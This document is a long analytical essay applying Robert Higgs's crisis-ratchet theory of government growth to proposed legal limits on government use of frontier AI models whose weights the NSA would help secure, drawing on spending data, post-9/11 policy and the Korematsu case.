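# The crisis ratchet in government power and what it predicts for limits on government use of secured AI models

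## The ratchet claim and the proposed limit on government use of AI

The ratchet is the pattern in which state power grows during a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back. The American economic historian Robert Higgs gave the idea its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US federal government grew through two world wars and the Great Depression. Economists have disputed it since, mostly with figures on public spending. Governments have now begun to help private companies protect their most capable artificial intelligence models from theft. The ratchet claim bears on whether a law can allow that help without also letting the government use the models as it likes, which is unclear.

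Suppose a foreign intelligence service tries to steal an American developer's best AI model. The developer's security staff cannot stop such a capable attacker, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends military networks, comes in to help. Congress has passed a law that lets the agency protect the model but not use it for its own ends. A few years later, during a war or after a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, officials argue that the model, which the agency can already access, could save lives. Does the limit hold? If not, is it restored after the emergency?

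### What the agency would guard, and what it could do with it

A thief's main target would be the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. RAND (2024), a research organisation whose five-level security scale has become a common yardstick for AI developers, singled out the weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: the data, the computing time and the improvements in method. Training GPT-4, a leading model of its day, reportedly cost $78 million. Someone with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they might work out from the weights, and computers to run it on, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). These figures date from 2024, and only the gap between them matters here. The developer's monitoring and restrictions would not apply to a thief's copy.

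The limits also would not bind anyone else with a copy of the weights. An agency given the weights to guard could run the model without the developer knowing.

Security assistance means government help in protecting an AI developer from theft or sabotage. Some forms bring the government closer to the model's weights than others. The government needs no access to warn a company that a hacking group has targeted its staff. A red-team exercise, in which friendly attackers try to break in, shows the agency where the defences are weak. Storing the weights at a guarded government site puts them on government property. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in defence and intelligence, lists several forms of help, including threat intelligence, personnel vetting and better security for data centres. A proposal from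 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, goes further. It includes quarterly red-team attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA, some of them with an insider's credentials, and data centres that the government would own and run jointly with industry, on the model of the national laboratories.

The use that matters for the example law is running the model for the government's own purposes, such as sifting intercepted messages or looking for a way into a foreign network. It is not always clear what counts. "Access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through a service the company controls, runs a version inside a government environment, or receives it for security testing, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The company clearly keeps the ability to monitor and refuse use only in the first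 case. Some work is also both protection and use. Officials told the *New York Times*, whose reporting Defense One relayed, that the NSA was trying out Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws. The NSA was using it to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

A firewall is a legal rule that keeps security assistance separate from government use of the models being protected. It is a use limit, meaning a rule on what a power or tool may be used for rather than who may have it. An agency could therefore hold the keys to the building, or even a copy of the weights, and the firewall would still govern what it did with them. A firewall need not ban government use altogether. An agency could still buy access on negotiated terms, as other customers do, but it could not gain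 the use of a model as a by-product of guarding it.

### Why developers might want help and critics fear it

IFP argues that state help is needed because no existing facility or security plan can both run frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) at full scale and defend them against the most capable states. It says the market will not close this gap because a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals do not will fall behind them. The latest public evidence on developers' security is thin but consistent with this argument. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, where level 5 is designed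 to defend against the most capable adversaries. Reuters could not verify the report.

Insiders are a separate worry. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, and a former Google engineer was convicted in January of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Mint reports both cases in *AI national security threat*. Neither case was mainly about model weights, but both involve people with a legitimate reason to be in the building, and a state can investigate such people's backgrounds in ways that an employer cannot. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) conclude more broadly in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of the frontier labs is a national security responsibility and not a private business decision.

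The difficulty is that the agency guarding the models also wants to use them. Defense One reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Critics also doubt that cooperation stays voluntary once the NSA is involved. They object, for example, to Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which directs agencies to work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered". Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objecting that the agency makes this decision with a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest", and that developers choose only whether to hand over access afterwards.

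The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made the fear that government assistance will turn into control more concrete. Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. If officials push that hard as customers, critics can reasonably ask how they would behave when guarding the data centre. But the dispute was over a purchase, and nobody involved obtained a model by protecting it. The NSA was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's blacklist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Defense One later reported that the agency had special arrangements with the company. A firewall would not prevent such negotiated use. The danger that assistance itself leads to control is, for now, inferred from incentives.

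### Three things that can ratchet

Whether the inference is good depends partly on what happened to limits in earlier emergencies, which the ratchet claim describes. Higgs observes in *Government Growth* that much of each wartime expansion went away when the war ended, but some of it stayed and set a permanently higher level. The Independent Institute, the book's publisher, summarizes this as "two steps forward, one step back". Higgs finds that what stayed was in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and also in opinion, since people who have lived under an active government for fifteen years come to expect one.

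He warns that no single measure captures all this, and distinguishes the size of government from its scope (how many separate matters it tries to influence) and its power (its authority and capacity to apply coercive force). A slightly different division helps in analyzing a firewall, one that separates the size of government, the list of its powers, and the limits on how it may use them.

Size is the easiest aspect of government growth to measure. In the table Higgs reproduces, US government spending rose from 7.5% of GDP in 1913 to 12.1% in 1920, 19.7% in 1937 and 27.0% in 1960.

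A government's list of powers is everything it may lawfully do, such as fix rents, conscript soldiers or run a pension scheme. The list can grow well before the budget does, or even if the budget doesn't grow. Higgs notes that the Social Security Act of 1935 enlarged the federal government's powers at once but took two decades to have a major effect on federal spending. New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, are a lasting power that would hardly show up in spending figures.

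Limits on use fall under what Higgs calls power, and he does not treat them separately in that article. They deserve separate treatment because they can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose an agency may collect foreigners' messages but may not search them for information about its own country's citizens. If a court or legislature lifts the ban on searching, the agency gains no money and no new authority to collect, but it has much more power over the people the ban protected.

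A firewall is a limit on use, so evidence about spending bears on it only indirectly. Spending figures can show that crises lastingly change what voters and officials will accept, but not that a ban on using something wears away. Limits might well behave differently from budgets, though it is hard to predict in which direction. Large wartime budgets create beneficiaries with a reason to defend them; the Independent Institute's summary describes how defence contractors became a potent lobby after 1945. A loosened limit creates fewer such beneficiaries, which should make it easier to restore. But leaving it loose costs taxpayers almost nothing, and if the use is secret, few people know that the limit needs restoring.

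### Who can change a firewall

Who has the authority to loosen a limit depends on its legal form. A firewall could take one or more of four legal forms.

| Legal form | Who can change it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | A new act; courts and government lawyers can also shift its meaning by interpretation |
| Executive directive | The president alone | A new directive, which may be secret |
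| Contract term | The company and the agency together | Renegotiation; either side may also end the contract where its terms allow |
| Court order | The judge who issued it, or a higher court | A later ruling or an appeal; Congress can also change the law behind the order |

An executive directive is the quickest kind of limit to adopt and to revoke. A single sentence in the White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's directive on the same subject. The new memorandum also has a standard closing clause under which it creates no right enforceable in court. A firewall in this form would bind officials for as long as the president wanted it to, and a developer who caught an agency breaking it could not sue under the directive.

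A developer can enforce a contract term, but only if the customer agrees to sign it. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms. In the same memorandum, the president told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or alter a system the military relies on without the government's approval. A developer that needs the government's protection as well as its business would be in an even weaker position.

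Court orders come late and are often provisional. In Anthropic's lawsuit, a federal judge had temporarily blocked parts of the government's action by August 2026. A court can act only when somebody brings a case, and a developer cannot bring one if it does not know what an agency is doing with its model.

Statute is the last of the four and, on paper, the hardest to undo. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, disagree somewhat about how far to trust it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, asks whether the lab, the executive through its own reading of "lawful", the courts or Congress should draw the line on use. He chooses Congress, because legislation would make the commitment credible. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also wants Congress to pay close attention, but he reports growing concern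 that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. If a statute's key word is "lawful" or "protect", its effect depends heavily on who interprets it first, and in an intelligence agency that is usually the agency's own lawyers.

Reformers often recommend sunset clauses, which end a legal provision on a set date unless the legislature renews it, as a cure for the ratchet. A sunset clause on a government power restrains the government because the power lapses if the legislature does nothing, but a sunset clause on the firewall itself would remove the limit if Congress did nothing.

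### What would count as evidence

A test of the ratchet claim should measure retention, the share of a crisis expansion that remains after the crisis, compared with what would have happened without it. That comparison is the main difficulty. An Econlib (2014) post quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. The table in Higgs's article supports this. Between 1913 and 1920, government spending rose from 12.7% to 26.2% of GDP in Britain, but only from 10.4% to 10.9% in Sweden. By 1996 it was 64.1% in Sweden and 43.0% in Britain. War plainly produced the British jump, but a country can reach and exceed that level of spending without going to war. For limits on government use of AI, the equivalent test is whether similar limits loosened at about the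 same pace where there was no emergency.

A second problem is that Higgs's theory can be hard to test, because he does not claim that every crisis enlarges the state. In the depression of the 1890s, unemployment reached 18% and President Grover Cleveland still refused federal relief. Higgs attributes this to the classical-liberal opinions of Cleveland and his allies. That reading is plausible, but if the climate of opinion can always explain why a crisis changed nothing, no case can refute the theory. Testing it requires describing the climate of opinion before looking at the outcome.

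With those cautions, a case supports the ratchet claim if officials or lawmakers loosened a use limit in an emergency and, after the danger passed, the limit stayed looser than the earlier trend would have left it. The support is stronger if the government then used the freedom for purposes unrelated to the emergency. A case counts against the claim if the limit held under pressure, came back in full within a few years, or was already loosening at the same rate before the emergency. Repeated renewal by a legislature is harder to classify. It may mean that a properly informed public wants the power, but on Higgs's account the ratchet works partly by getting the public used to a power.

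Both the text of a rule and how agencies apply it need checking, since an agency can stretch an exception without any change to the text. Secret practices tend to become known years later, so recent limits will look stronger than they are. The record is also biased toward failures, because broken limits produce scandals, inquiries and lawsuits, while an agency that kept to its rules through an emergency leaves historians much less to find.

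## How a crisis enlarges government and how much stays

Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, drew the ratchet as a line on a graph. The line rises slowly in normal times, jumps when a crisis begins, and stays flat while the emergency lasts. When the emergency ends, the line falls, but only to a point above where the old path would have been by then, and from there it rises slowly again. The vertical axis is an ideal index of government's size that nobody can calculate, so the graph illustrates a claim about history and does not plot data.

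An episode counts as a ratchet only if government grows suddenly, then shrinks a good deal without returning to the growth path it was on before the crisis, and stays above that path indefinitely. Higgs calls the last condition critical. If government drifted back to its old path over thirty years, the crisis would have had a long but temporary effect. He does not claim that crises cause all growth in government, since government was already growing before the crisis.

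### Normal times and the rush at the start

In normal times almost every important proposal has organized opponents, who usually block or weaken it. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, compares the result to a logjam on a slow river. Lobbies, officials and campaigners still draft plans more ambitious than anyone would accept at the time, and they promote these plans so that the public will not find them shocking later.

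In a crisis, frightened people want officials to "do something", but few know exactly what, so they defer to whoever is in charge. Much of what the government then adopts was proposed before the crisis. Higgs describes the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the surveillance and policing law that Congress passed within weeks of the 11 September attacks, as mostly provisions the Justice Department had long wanted. Farm lobbies had likewise sought most of the subsidies in the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933. Each group drops its usual objections to the others' plans in return for getting its own. The president gains most from the rush, because so many groups compete for attention that even powerful lobbies can go unnoticed, and access to him decides which plans go forward. Raymond Moley, who screened proposals for Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, recalled receiving dozens of plans for rescuing industry.

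If this is right, someone may have drafted the emergency exception to a firewall years before the emergency. The NSA's deputy director has already said publicly that his agency wants access to every model.

### Why officials prefer controls to taxes

A government at war has to do more of what it already does, which is tax people and pay for soldiers and weapons. But it could hire men instead of drafting them and buy raw materials instead of seizing them, so Higgs thinks the kind of growth seen in wars needs explaining. Drafting and seizing widen the government's authority over economic decisions. He reserves the capitalized name "Big Government" for that wider authority and uses lowercase "big" for a government that merely spends more.

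His explanation is that controls hide costs. He assumes that officials have their own aims, rather than simply carrying out the wishes of voters or lobbies, and that they are freest to pursue those aims in an emergency. They still need public support, which falls as people notice what a policy costs them. People notice the cost of a draft or a price ceiling less readily than a tax because they get no bill for it.

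Suppose an army needs a million soldiers and would have to offer $60,000 a year to get that many volunteers. Hiring them costs $60 billion a year, which taxpayers will see in the budget. If the government instead drafts a million men and pays them $20,000 a year each, only $20 billion appears in the budget. The soldiers lose the other $40 billion in pay, and that loss appears in no public account.

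Higgs finds a peacetime example in the Adamson Act of 1916. The railway unions threatened a national strike, and Congress averted it with an eight-hour law that in effect raised wages without letting the companies raise their rates to match. The Supreme Court upheld the act by five votes to four. Justice Pitney pointed out in dissent that if the public needed the trains to run, Congress could perhaps have paid the men from public money.

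Defenders of wartime controls reply that markets move too slowly and that private firms will not risk retooling for a war of unknown length. Higgs answers that if a command economy can produce something, the workers and materials for it must exist, so the question is whether people would have supplied them at a price that taxes could cover. He concedes that they might not have, because paying every soldier and investor what they would freely accept could cost more than a government can raise. He concludes that the government then values the war more than its citizens do.

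That conclusion is hasty. A man may want his country to win and still hope that someone else does the fighting, and he may refuse a high chance of death at any pay. His refusal to enlist at the going rate therefore shows little about how much he values victory. So some controls probably solve a real problem of getting people to contribute to something they all want, as well as hide its cost. The concealment argument is stronger for price ceilings and the allocation of materials than for the draft.

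The crisis ratchet argument carries over fairly well to AI models. An agency that wants to use a model it is guarding can buy access, which takes money and the developer's agreement, or run the copy it already holds, which needs neither. The licence fee would be small beside a defence budget, though, so officials would probably be tempted more by escaping the developer's conditions than by saving money.

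### Why government does not shrink all the way back

While the emergency lasts, people get used to the controls. Administrators improve their procedures, so the rules become less irritating, and nobody learns how the market would have handled the problem. Some people build careers or profitable businesses inside the new system. Critics who predicted tyranny lose credibility when elections go ahead on schedule and churches stay open. Higgs compares this to engineers learning mostly about the machines they already use, which improves those machines and gives everyone a reason to keep using them.

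When the danger passes, the government abolishes many controls, but agencies and their clients resist. An agency's benefits usually go to a few people who care a great deal, while its costs are spread thinly across everyone else. According to the Independent Institute, a hundred firms received two-thirds of the war business in the Second World War, so the beneficiaries of military spending were few and easy to organize.

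Many scholars stop at this explanation, but Higgs thinks it is incomplete. Bureaucrats' desire to protect their jobs does not explain why judges read the Constitution differently after a crisis, or why new statutes bind private firms directly. An ambitious politician could also make a name by attacking a wasteful agency, as Senator William Proxmire did with his Golden Fleece Awards. If none does, most voters probably do not mind what the agency does. Higgs therefore puts most weight on a change in ideology, which he defined in his book as "a somewhat coherent, rather comprehensive belief system about social relations".

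Coyne, in his edited collection *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, points out that retrenchment can itself help cause this change. When people see the government give up some of its emergency powers, they worry less that they will lose all their freedoms in a crisis. A visible partial retreat can therefore make it easier for the government to keep the rest. So if an agency publicly announced that it had returned most of its emergency access, that would be weak evidence that the firewall had been fully restored.

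Government then returns to slow growth from its new level. Higgs also considers the possibility that crises keep the slow growth going. Several scholars have argued that high taxes during the world wars accustomed people to the taxes that later paid for the welfare state. On that view, peacetime growth would eventually have leveled off without the wars.

A weakness of Higgs's explanation is that nobody can observe ideology directly. He compares it to technical progress, which economists usually estimate as a residual, the growth in output left after counting extra labour and machinery. The residual also includes anything else they failed to count. Higgs is aware of this problem and proposes looking for shifts in the rhetoric and values of opinion leaders, and checking polls and the position statements of business groups. Without such evidence, ideology is just a name for whatever the interests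 of agencies and lobbies don't explain.

### The displacement effect and later versions of the theory

The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had proposed a related idea in 1961, in a study of public spending in the United Kingdom since 1890. In settled times, they argued, people's sense of a tolerable tax burden limits government spending. A war pushes taxes far above that level. By the time it ends, people are used to paying more, and the government keeps much of the revenue for civilian purposes. They called this the displacement effect. They added that wars expose social problems, such as poor health among recruits, which governments then feel obliged to address.

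The two theories agree that a crisis changes what the public will accept, but they disagree about how. In Peacock and Wiseman's theory, people get used to higher taxes. In Higgs's, officials turn to controls because taxes are too visible. Both could be true of the same war, since the United States sharply raised taxes and imposed controls in the 1940s. Peacock and Wiseman's displacement effect is much easier to test because it concerns money.

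The powers and spending that survive a crisis may differ from those the crisis created. In the United States, the share of national income going to transfers, such as pensions and veterans' benefits, has tended to rise as the defence share fell after a war, so revenue once spent on the military went to other uses. Similarly, an agency that obtained access to a secured AI model to repel an attack might keep that access and use it for ordinary intelligence work.

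In recent work, the economists Coyne and Hall adapt Higgs's model to overlapping crises, using the example of American nuclear weapons, which the government built in one emergency and multiplied in the next. The Cold War followed the Second World War so closely that there was little time for a full retrenchment in between. They also use ideology to explain why the United States has not used the weapons in war since 1945. Their explanation matters for limits on government use of AI models because the government kept a vast new capability, yet beliefs about its proper use held back the people who controlled it.

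Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, argues that people inside and around the state help to produce crises and to justify the response, whereas Higgs mostly treats an emergency as something that happens to a government. In her account, these people combine self-interest with moral argument when they defend what they have gained. If she is right, a firewall that lapses in "an emergency" is only as strong as the procedure for declaring one. An attack that shuts down a power grid is hard to invent, but officials have much more room for judgement about a warning that a rival is about to steal a model, particularly if the evidence is secret.

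### Measuring what stays

Retention puts a number on the part of the expansion that survives:

R = (A − T) / (P − T)

P is the peak, A is the level afterwards, and T is the level expected without the crisis. R is 0 if the whole expansion disappears and 1 if none of it does.

Suppose a government spends 40% of national income at the height of a war and 16% ten years later. If it would have spent 10% without the war, then R = (16 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 6/30, or 0.20, meaning that a fifth of the wartime expansion remained. A second economist might think that government was already growing before the war and would have reached 13% anyway. Then R = (16 − 13) / (40 − 13) = 3/27, or about 0.11. The two estimates differ almost by a factor of two, even though they use the same observed spending, because they assume different levels of spending without the war.

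| Assumed level without the war (T) | Reasoning behind it | Retention (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Government would have stayed at its pre-war level | 0.20 |
| 11% | Pre-war growth would have faded without the crisis | 0.17 |
| 13% | Pre-war growth would have continued | 0.11 |
| 16% | Pre-war growth was about to speed up | 0 |

The estimate of retention partly reflects the theory it is supposed to test, because that theory influences the choice of T. Someone who accepts Higgs's bolder claim, that crises keep peacetime growth going, will choose a low T and find higher retention, while someone who thinks governments grow as countries get richer will choose a high T and may find none.

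The formula uses a single T, but the expected level may rise between the peak and the later date. If it was 10% at the peak and 13% ten years later, the more exact calculation is (16 − 13) / (40 − 10), or 0.10. Because Higgs requires government to stay above its old path, one measurement is not enough. Retention of 0.20 after ten years and 0.02 after forty would indicate a slow recovery. When crises overlap, the formula may have no usable A, because the next emergency starts before the last one has receded.

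Applying the formula to a use limit requires a count, such as the number of times an agency ran a model for purposes other than protecting the model. An agency could log those runs, but outsiders would need access to the log and a figure for the use the government would have bought anyway.

### What the spending data show

Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending*, looked for ratchets in US federal spending since 1800. There seemed to be four, after the Civil War, the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. He then adjusted for war-related spending and for the similarity of each year's budget to the previous year's, which makes any shock fade slowly even if it has no permanent effect. Only the ratchets after the First World War and the Depression were still clear. Both events happened near the time, early in the twentieth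 century, when the underlying growth of federal spending became much faster. A single lasting change in the growth rate can look like two ratchets on a chart, so Holcombe thought the result cast doubt on the ratchet theory. He thought the better question was why the trend was so much steeper in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

Holcombe (1997), in *Federal Government Growth Before the New Deal*, dates the modern period of growth to the Progressive Era, the years of reform before the First World War. If he is right, T was already climbing in 1917, and the government kept less of its wartime growth than it appears to have kept.

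Higgs agrees with much of that chronology. He holds that crises could produce ratchets only after Progressive ideas had spread, which he says is why the depression of the 1890s left so little behind. Government spending per head grew by an average of 3.3% a year in the 1890s and 12.1% a year in the 1930s. The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether the crises added anything to a change in opinion that had already begun. Statistics cannot separate the effects of the crises from those of the change in opinion, because there were only two big ratchets and one big change in opinion, all within a few decades in one country.

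Evidence from other countries ought to help test the ratchet, which is why the argument over Sweden matters. Tyler Cowen objected that Sweden was neutral but also ended up with a very large government. He added that many Western governments were already growing before the First World War, and that growth was strong in the 1970s although the 1960s had been prosperous and fairly calm. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in an Econlib (2014) post that the Swedish example had once changed his mind. But Sweden had paid for an emergency even though it avoided the fighting, and when Caplan looked at the figures, he found that the Second World War had raised government's share of national product by 25 percentage points there, against 35 in the United States.

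Cowen replied under the post that the charts weakened Higgs's case, because Sweden returned after the war to its earlier path. Caplan accused him of changing the argument. Caplan saw a steeper path from the 1930s onwards, with some but not all of the wartime growth receding after 1945. A reader named Greg correctly pointed out that the answer depended on where the trend line started, since Swedish spending had risen around 1930, fallen back and risen again. This is the same problem as choosing T. Caplan's figures do weaken Cowen's original example, because Sweden no longer serves as a country without a crisis. But they do not support the ratchet theory, because its critics would expect a wartime spike followed by a return to trend.

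Government has also grown strongly where emergencies have less direct effect. American state governments employed just over 1.1 million people in 1955 and 5.4 million in July 2024, while local government employment rose from 3.5 million to nearly 15 million. Federal employment rose only from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million. The federal figures understate growth because they leave out contractors, but schools and city services did not expand because of wars. European governments spent around 10% of national income at the end of the nineteenth century and spend close to 50% now. Tullock's encyclopedia entry *Government Spending* concludes that economists do not really know why governments have grown.

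The spending evidence for a ratchet is therefore weak. A ratchet fits one country's experience in the first half of the twentieth century, and even there a change in trend explains much of the data.

### What spending leaves out

Higgs replied to critics of this sort in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*. He complained that economists took his claim to be about spending "and nothing more", or treated emergencies as outliers, or expected a theory of American history to fit every country in every century. He had always meant the government's scope and power as well. He gave the example of the men who worked under Henry Stimson, secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Ambitious lawyers and academics acquired a taste for power in wartime Washington and kept it, along with their contacts, when they went home. Several of Stimson's men, such as John McCloy and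 Robert Lovett, shaped American foreign policy after the war, an influence that spending figures could not measure.

The example applies closely to secured models. Analysts who used a frontier model freely during an emergency would still know what it could do for them after the rule was restored, and they would be better placed than others to argue for an exception next time.

If the most important legacies lie outside the statistics, as this reply holds, then the statistics can't support the theory, and historians have to judge case by case which changes to count. Changes in scope also tend to show up in budgets eventually, as Econlib's encyclopedia entry on government growth acknowledges, so very long spending series should retain some trace of them.

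Warren Samuels, an economist who studied how law shapes markets, objected to how Higgs decides what to count. He argued that a particular ideological view drives Higgs's whole explanation, and that Higgs misunderstands how far economic command and control already extends. In the early twentieth century, for example, American judges often ended strikes by issuing injunctions, which police could enforce. In 1935 Congress gave workers a legal right to organize, and Higgs lists that act among the landmarks of federal control over the economy. Someone who shares Samuels's position can answer that the state was already using force in labour disputes and changed whose side it was on. If Higgs's categories treat the older rules as the free market, almost any reform in a crisis will count as government growth.

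This is a serious objection to the general history, and Higgs's reply about scope does not answer it, because the dispute is over how to measure scope. The objection is weaker against a narrower claim about use limits. A statute that forbids an agency to run a model for its own purposes sets a written baseline, and people with very different politics can agree on whether the agency has crossed it.

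### Government after 11 September 2001

A year after the attacks, Dudley and Yandle (2002), in *Is 9/11 a Crisis to be followed by a Leviathan*, checked whether Higgs's pattern was appearing again. In a Gallup poll on 10 September, 55% of Americans said the government was doing too much and 36% wanted it to do more. By 6 October, 41% thought it was doing too much and 50% wanted more. Trust in the federal government reached its highest level since the 1960s. Higgs's expansion stage requires this change of mood, but Dudley and Yandle wrote that they knew of no way to predict whether it would last.

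After the September 11 attacks, Congress made airport security screening a federal job for at least three years. The new agency asked for $1.3 billion for 2002 and $4.8 billion for 2003, with more than 41,000 staff. President Bush's 2003 budget put federal spending on regulation at $24.0 billion, more than 10% above 2001 after inflation but almost 4% below 2002. Treating 2001 as the expected level and 2002 as the peak gives a retention of about 0.7. But that is only one year after the peak, while the emergency was still going on, and the later figures were planned spending.

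Dudley and Yandle also judged the effects of earlier wars from charts, without statistical tests, and sometimes interpreted them in the ratchet's favor. They took rising federal employment after wars as a sign of the ratchet, but when employment fell after 1990, they suggested that technology and contracting out might be hiding the effect. Their preferred measure was the number of pages in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily record of rules and notices. It seemed to grow faster after each crisis, though they admitted that page counts are a poor guide to what the rules do. They also found that social regulation, such as environmental and safety rules, grew fastest in the 1970s, after the Vietnam War.

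They did make a checkable prediction, that the new Department of Homeland Security would last for decades. It has lasted so far. The department grew from 180,000 employees and a budget of $19.5 billion in 2002 to more than 240,000 employees and a budget of more than $50.5 billion by 2020, though the budget figures aren't adjusted for inflation. The crisis added less than the department's size suggests, because the government built it from twenty-two existing agencies.

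The most telling example in their study concerns bank rules. In the late 1990s the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed that banks should get to know their customers and watch for unusual activity, but withdrew the plan after a hostile public reaction. After the September 11 attacks, the Treasury issued very similar rules under the PATRIOT Act and met little dissent. More than twenty years later, American banks still have to verify their customers' identities. This is much as Higgs would predict, and hardly any of this expansion of government power appears in the federal budget. But the European Community had imposed similar checks on its banks in 1991, so the United States might have adopted some of these rules anyway.

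## Whether emergencies permanently weaken legal limits

The bank rules of 2001 changed the law much more than the budget, and lawyers have their own version of the ratchet to explain such changes. Higgs puts most weight on what people come to accept. Many lawyers worry instead that a court or legislature that gives way in a crisis leaves behind a legal authority for later officials to use. Bradley (2013) describes two related fears: the government may seize the chance to ratchet up its power, and the precedent it sets may distort the law in calmer times. The fear about precedent can be written as an argument:

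1. In a crisis, courts and legislatures defer to the executive and allow things they would normally forbid.
2. Their decision becomes a precedent, meaning a ruling, statute or official legal opinion that later officials can rely on.
3. The precedent outlives the crisis.
4. Each emergency therefore leaves legal limits looser than before, and the next one starts from there.

Hardly anyone disputes that Congress and the courts have deferred to the president more in most major wars than in peacetime. Even the law professors Posner and Vermeule, who reject the ratchet argument in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), accept this. There are exceptions, such as the Supreme Court's refusal in 1952 to let President Truman seize the steel mills during the Korean War. The dispute is mostly about whether precedents set in emergencies last, and whether they matter if they do.

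### The Korematsu case

In February 1942, ten weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorized the army to exclude people from military areas. The army used the order to expel everyone of Japanese ancestry from most of the West Coast. Fred Korematsu, an American-born welder, stayed in California and was convicted for it. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in December 1944.

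Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought a military order, even an unconstitutional one, would probably not outlast the emergency, but a judicial opinion approving it would. The principle then "lies about like a loaded weapon", he wrote, for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, take him to mean that the Court did more harm by bending the Constitution to justify the expulsion than the army did by carrying it out. Jackson would have left the army alone while refusing to approve what it did, but, as Tribe and Gudridge point out, he never worked out how a court could do both. In a criminal appeal, for example, the judges must either let the conviction stand or overturn it.

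On the same day, the Court ruled for Mitsuye Endo, a citizen whose loyalty the government did not dispute. The justices held that the agency running the camps had no legal power to detain loyal citizens. About 61,000 of them were in the camps, most for about two years. The justices avoided the constitutional question by reading the agency's authority narrowly. That is mildly encouraging for a statutory firewall, because judges who will not second-guess a general about military necessity may still enforce the words of a statute. But the army had announced the day before that it would lift the exclusion, so the ruling forced little change in policy.

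Criticism of *Korematsu* began as early as 1945, when the Yale law professor Eugene Rostow called the Japanese American cases a disaster. By the 1980s few constitutional scholars would defend the decision. President Ford symbolically rescinded Roosevelt's order in 1976. A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983, after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court that undercut the army's claims. Congress approved compensation for the surviving internees in 1988.

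The Supreme Court still had not overruled *Korematsu* when Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, asked whether judges might extend it to Arab Americans after another terrorist attack. In 2018 Chief Justice Roberts called the decision "gravely wrong the day it was decided" while upholding President Trump's ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sotomayor objected that the majority was repeating *Korematsu*'s logic by accepting a thin claim about national security.

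The decision also had an effect that Jackson did not expect. Although the majority ruled against Korematsu, it said that courts must give the "most rigid scrutiny" to laws that burden a single racial group. Later judges cited that standard when they struck down racial laws, including Virginia's ban on interracial marriage.

The Korematsu precedent stood for more than seventy years after the war, but no later government used it to lock up an ethnic group. It lost its authority long before the Supreme Court repudiated it in 2018, because scholars, former internees and politicians could read the opinion and attack it in public.

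### An unclear concept and a missing mechanism

Posner and Vermeule's first objection is that the concept of a ratchet is unclear. They take the claim to be that the executive comes out of each emergency with more power than it had before, so its power grows from one crisis to the next. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain this growth better than recurrent emergencies do. They add that people who fear the ratchet overlook opposite trends, such as the rise of individual rights. Americans could go to prison for denouncing the war in 1918, but not for denouncing the Gulf War in 1991. Whether legal limits on government have weakened overall depends on which limits one counts.

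This objection, like Samuels's to Higgs, is weaker when applied to a single limit on use that has a written baseline. The point about trends still applies, because intelligence agencies would probably use AI much more over the next decade even without a crisis, which would put some pressure on the rule.

Their second objection is that nobody has identified a mechanism for a ratchet, which would have to let power rise and then stop it from falling. Judges who relax a rule in wartime can tighten it again afterwards, and Ackerman describes them doing so in a cycle. They are suspicious of emergency powers in quiet years, become flexible in a crisis, regret it for a decade or two, and end up suspicious again.

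Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes described a faster way to restore legal limits after an emergency. In 1921 he wrote the opinion upholding rent control in Washington, DC, which Congress had justified by a wartime housing shortage. Three years later, he wrote that a law that depends on an emergency can stop being valid when the emergency ends, and that a court may inquire whether the emergency has ended. Vermeule's *Holmes on emergencies* discusses this kind of check as "ex post sunsetting by judges".

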